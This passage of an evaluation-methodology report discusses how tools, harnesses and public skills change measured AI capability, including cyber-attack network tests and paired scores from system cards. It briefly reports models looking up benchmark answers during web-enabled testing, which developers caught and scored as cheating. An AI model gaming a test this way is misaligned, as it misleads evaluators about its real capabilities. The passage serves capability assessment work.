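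Public skills make this worse because they can raise the risk between releases. In the invented example, a skill that appears a week after the new model's release would raise the model's success rate from 12% to 60%. The developer has already finished testing, and the skill's author may say the file is only text. By the next release, both the model and the skill are part of the baseline, so the 48-point rise may never appear in anyone's assessment. Reporting the curated score, along with its difference from a fixed earlier date, would at least show the rise.

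Whether a model's score comes from the arm with skills or the one without can also determine how much testing the model gets. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below. This is sensible, but it needs a rule about which score to use, because a model could be well below the best closed model without skills and close to it with them, as GLM 5.1 was to GPT-5.5. The paper also reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and models.

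### When a newer model no longer needs the toolkit

Models that need special tools to do something dangerous may soon be able to do it without them. In 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models on ten simulated computer networks of 25 to 50 machines. They built a toolkit called Incalmo that turned a model's general plans into specific commands. No model completed an attack without Incalmo, and the most any of them achieved was stealing a single file. Models using the toolkit fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four others.

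By January 2026, a newer model could do some of this work without the toolkit. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks using only standard open-source tools. One was a detailed simulation of the 2017 Equifax data breach, where the model succeeded in two of five attempts, according to a reader's comment quoting Anthropic under Schneier's post.

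An assessor who looked only at unaided scores in 2025 would have rated these models as almost harmless on this test. That rating would have been accurate for them without the toolkit, but it would have poorly predicted how the next generation performed. Anthropic explains that the toolkit had helped the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 by hiding technical details, and that the newer model could handle more of those details itself. In this case, an assessor could have used the aided score to anticipate what a later model would do with ordinary tools.

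One case can't show how often this happens. The networks had no active defences, the attacks relied on known weaknesses, and the researchers had built part of the toolkit with these scenarios in mind. The toolkit was still useful, since models had made progress on nine networks with it, while Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only a minority of networks without it. To find out how much the toolkit's value had fallen, one would also have to run Sonnet 4.5 with it.

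Comparing model generations is easier if the tasks and budgets stay fixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, running them on the same two simulated networks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance kept rising as the agents got more computation during the test, with no sign of levelling off. Testing a new model with a larger budget than an old one could therefore exaggerate the improvement between them.

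Two papers consider when training can replace a harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned to imitate other models that worked inside a harness. Models the same size as those they imitated performed worse, but larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler harnesses could narrow or close the gap. The paper also shows theoretically that, under an unproven but standard assumption about which problems are hard to solve, a harness that carries out a search can do things that a model limited to short reasoning can't. A newer model may well escape that limit, because it can be larger or reason for longer.

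*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that training now gives models abilities that developers used to build into the harness, such as choosing what to try next, recovering from errors and deciding when to stop. In its experiments on machine-learning engineering, adding hand-designed structure to an ordinary coding agent helped little and often did harm.

Stronger models don't always need less help. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three harnesses across five models on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness, and its scores differed by as much as 28 points between harnesses. An assessor therefore has to test even a strong model both with and without that help.

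### Converting a gain into training compute

In 2023, researchers tried to put such improvements on a single scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the *compute-equivalent gain* as the increase in training computation that would improve performance as much as the added tool, prompt or harness. If N(K) is the unaided score of a model trained with computation K, and C is that model's aided score, the compute-equivalent gain g satisfies

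N(gK) = C

If a skill raises a model's score from 30% to 50%, and a model trained with ten times the computation would score 50% without the skill, then the skill is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. Most of the improvements in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

The idea was useful at the time because it helped assessors see that a cheap addition might match an expensive new model. But the factor applies only to a particular model and task. The same skills help some pairings of model and harness much more than others, so no single factor describes how much a skill adds.

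For some skills, no conversion factor exists. For example, no amount of general training would teach a model an invented checksum rule that appears only in the skill file. AISI's results show that computation during the test also raises scores, so any conversion would have to hold it fixed. Recent skill experiments mostly report scores for each pairing of model and harness, without attempting a conversion.

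Davidson and colleagues also warned that improvements of this kind are hard to govern because they are cheap and many different people could develop them. That warning still applies, since registries now hold millions of skills and a model's developer controls very few of them.

### Scores with and without tools in system cards

Developers already report some scores in pairs. R&D World (2026) collected these results on Humanity's Last Exam from Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's launch materials:

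| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |

Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are nearly tied with tools, but Mythos 5 is 2.2 points ahead without them. Some of that lead may be chance, but if it is real, the newer model can answer more questions from memory and reasoning, and someone who saw only the scores with tools would miss the improvement. GPT-5.5 gained almost twice as much from tools as Mythos 5, but that comparison is less reliable because each company publishes results from its own setup.

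The phrase "with tools" can cover several kinds of help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a setup that also appears on a web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. When tested with tools, the model could search the web, open pages and run code. The harness also condensed the model's working text every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. The 7.9-point difference therefore combines the effects of new information, calculation and a way to keep working for longer, and it doesn't show which of these mattered.

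Web access also lets a model look up the benchmark's answers. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another model check the records of the runs, and marked an answer wrong if the check found that the tested model had looked it up. An appendix to the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists the blocked sites. Anthropic (2026) lowered the earlier Claude Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check found three more cases of cheating.

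Small details of a test's setup can matter. A few days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed its description of one test from a limit of 1 million tokens to an unlimited budget. Anyone who had followed the original description would have given their own agent a smaller token budget than Anthropic's had.

These paired scores are still a poor substitute for the three arms. The arm without tools resembles the no-skill arm, but it also removes the tools the agent needs to act. The arm with tools is closer to a registry arm, because the model has to find useful information for itself, and an open web search could turn up a public skill. The September card's table of contents lists a section on multi-agent harnesses but none on skills. To estimate what a release adds when good skills are available, a developer would have to run the new model and the best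 existing models with the same curated skills, tools and token budget.
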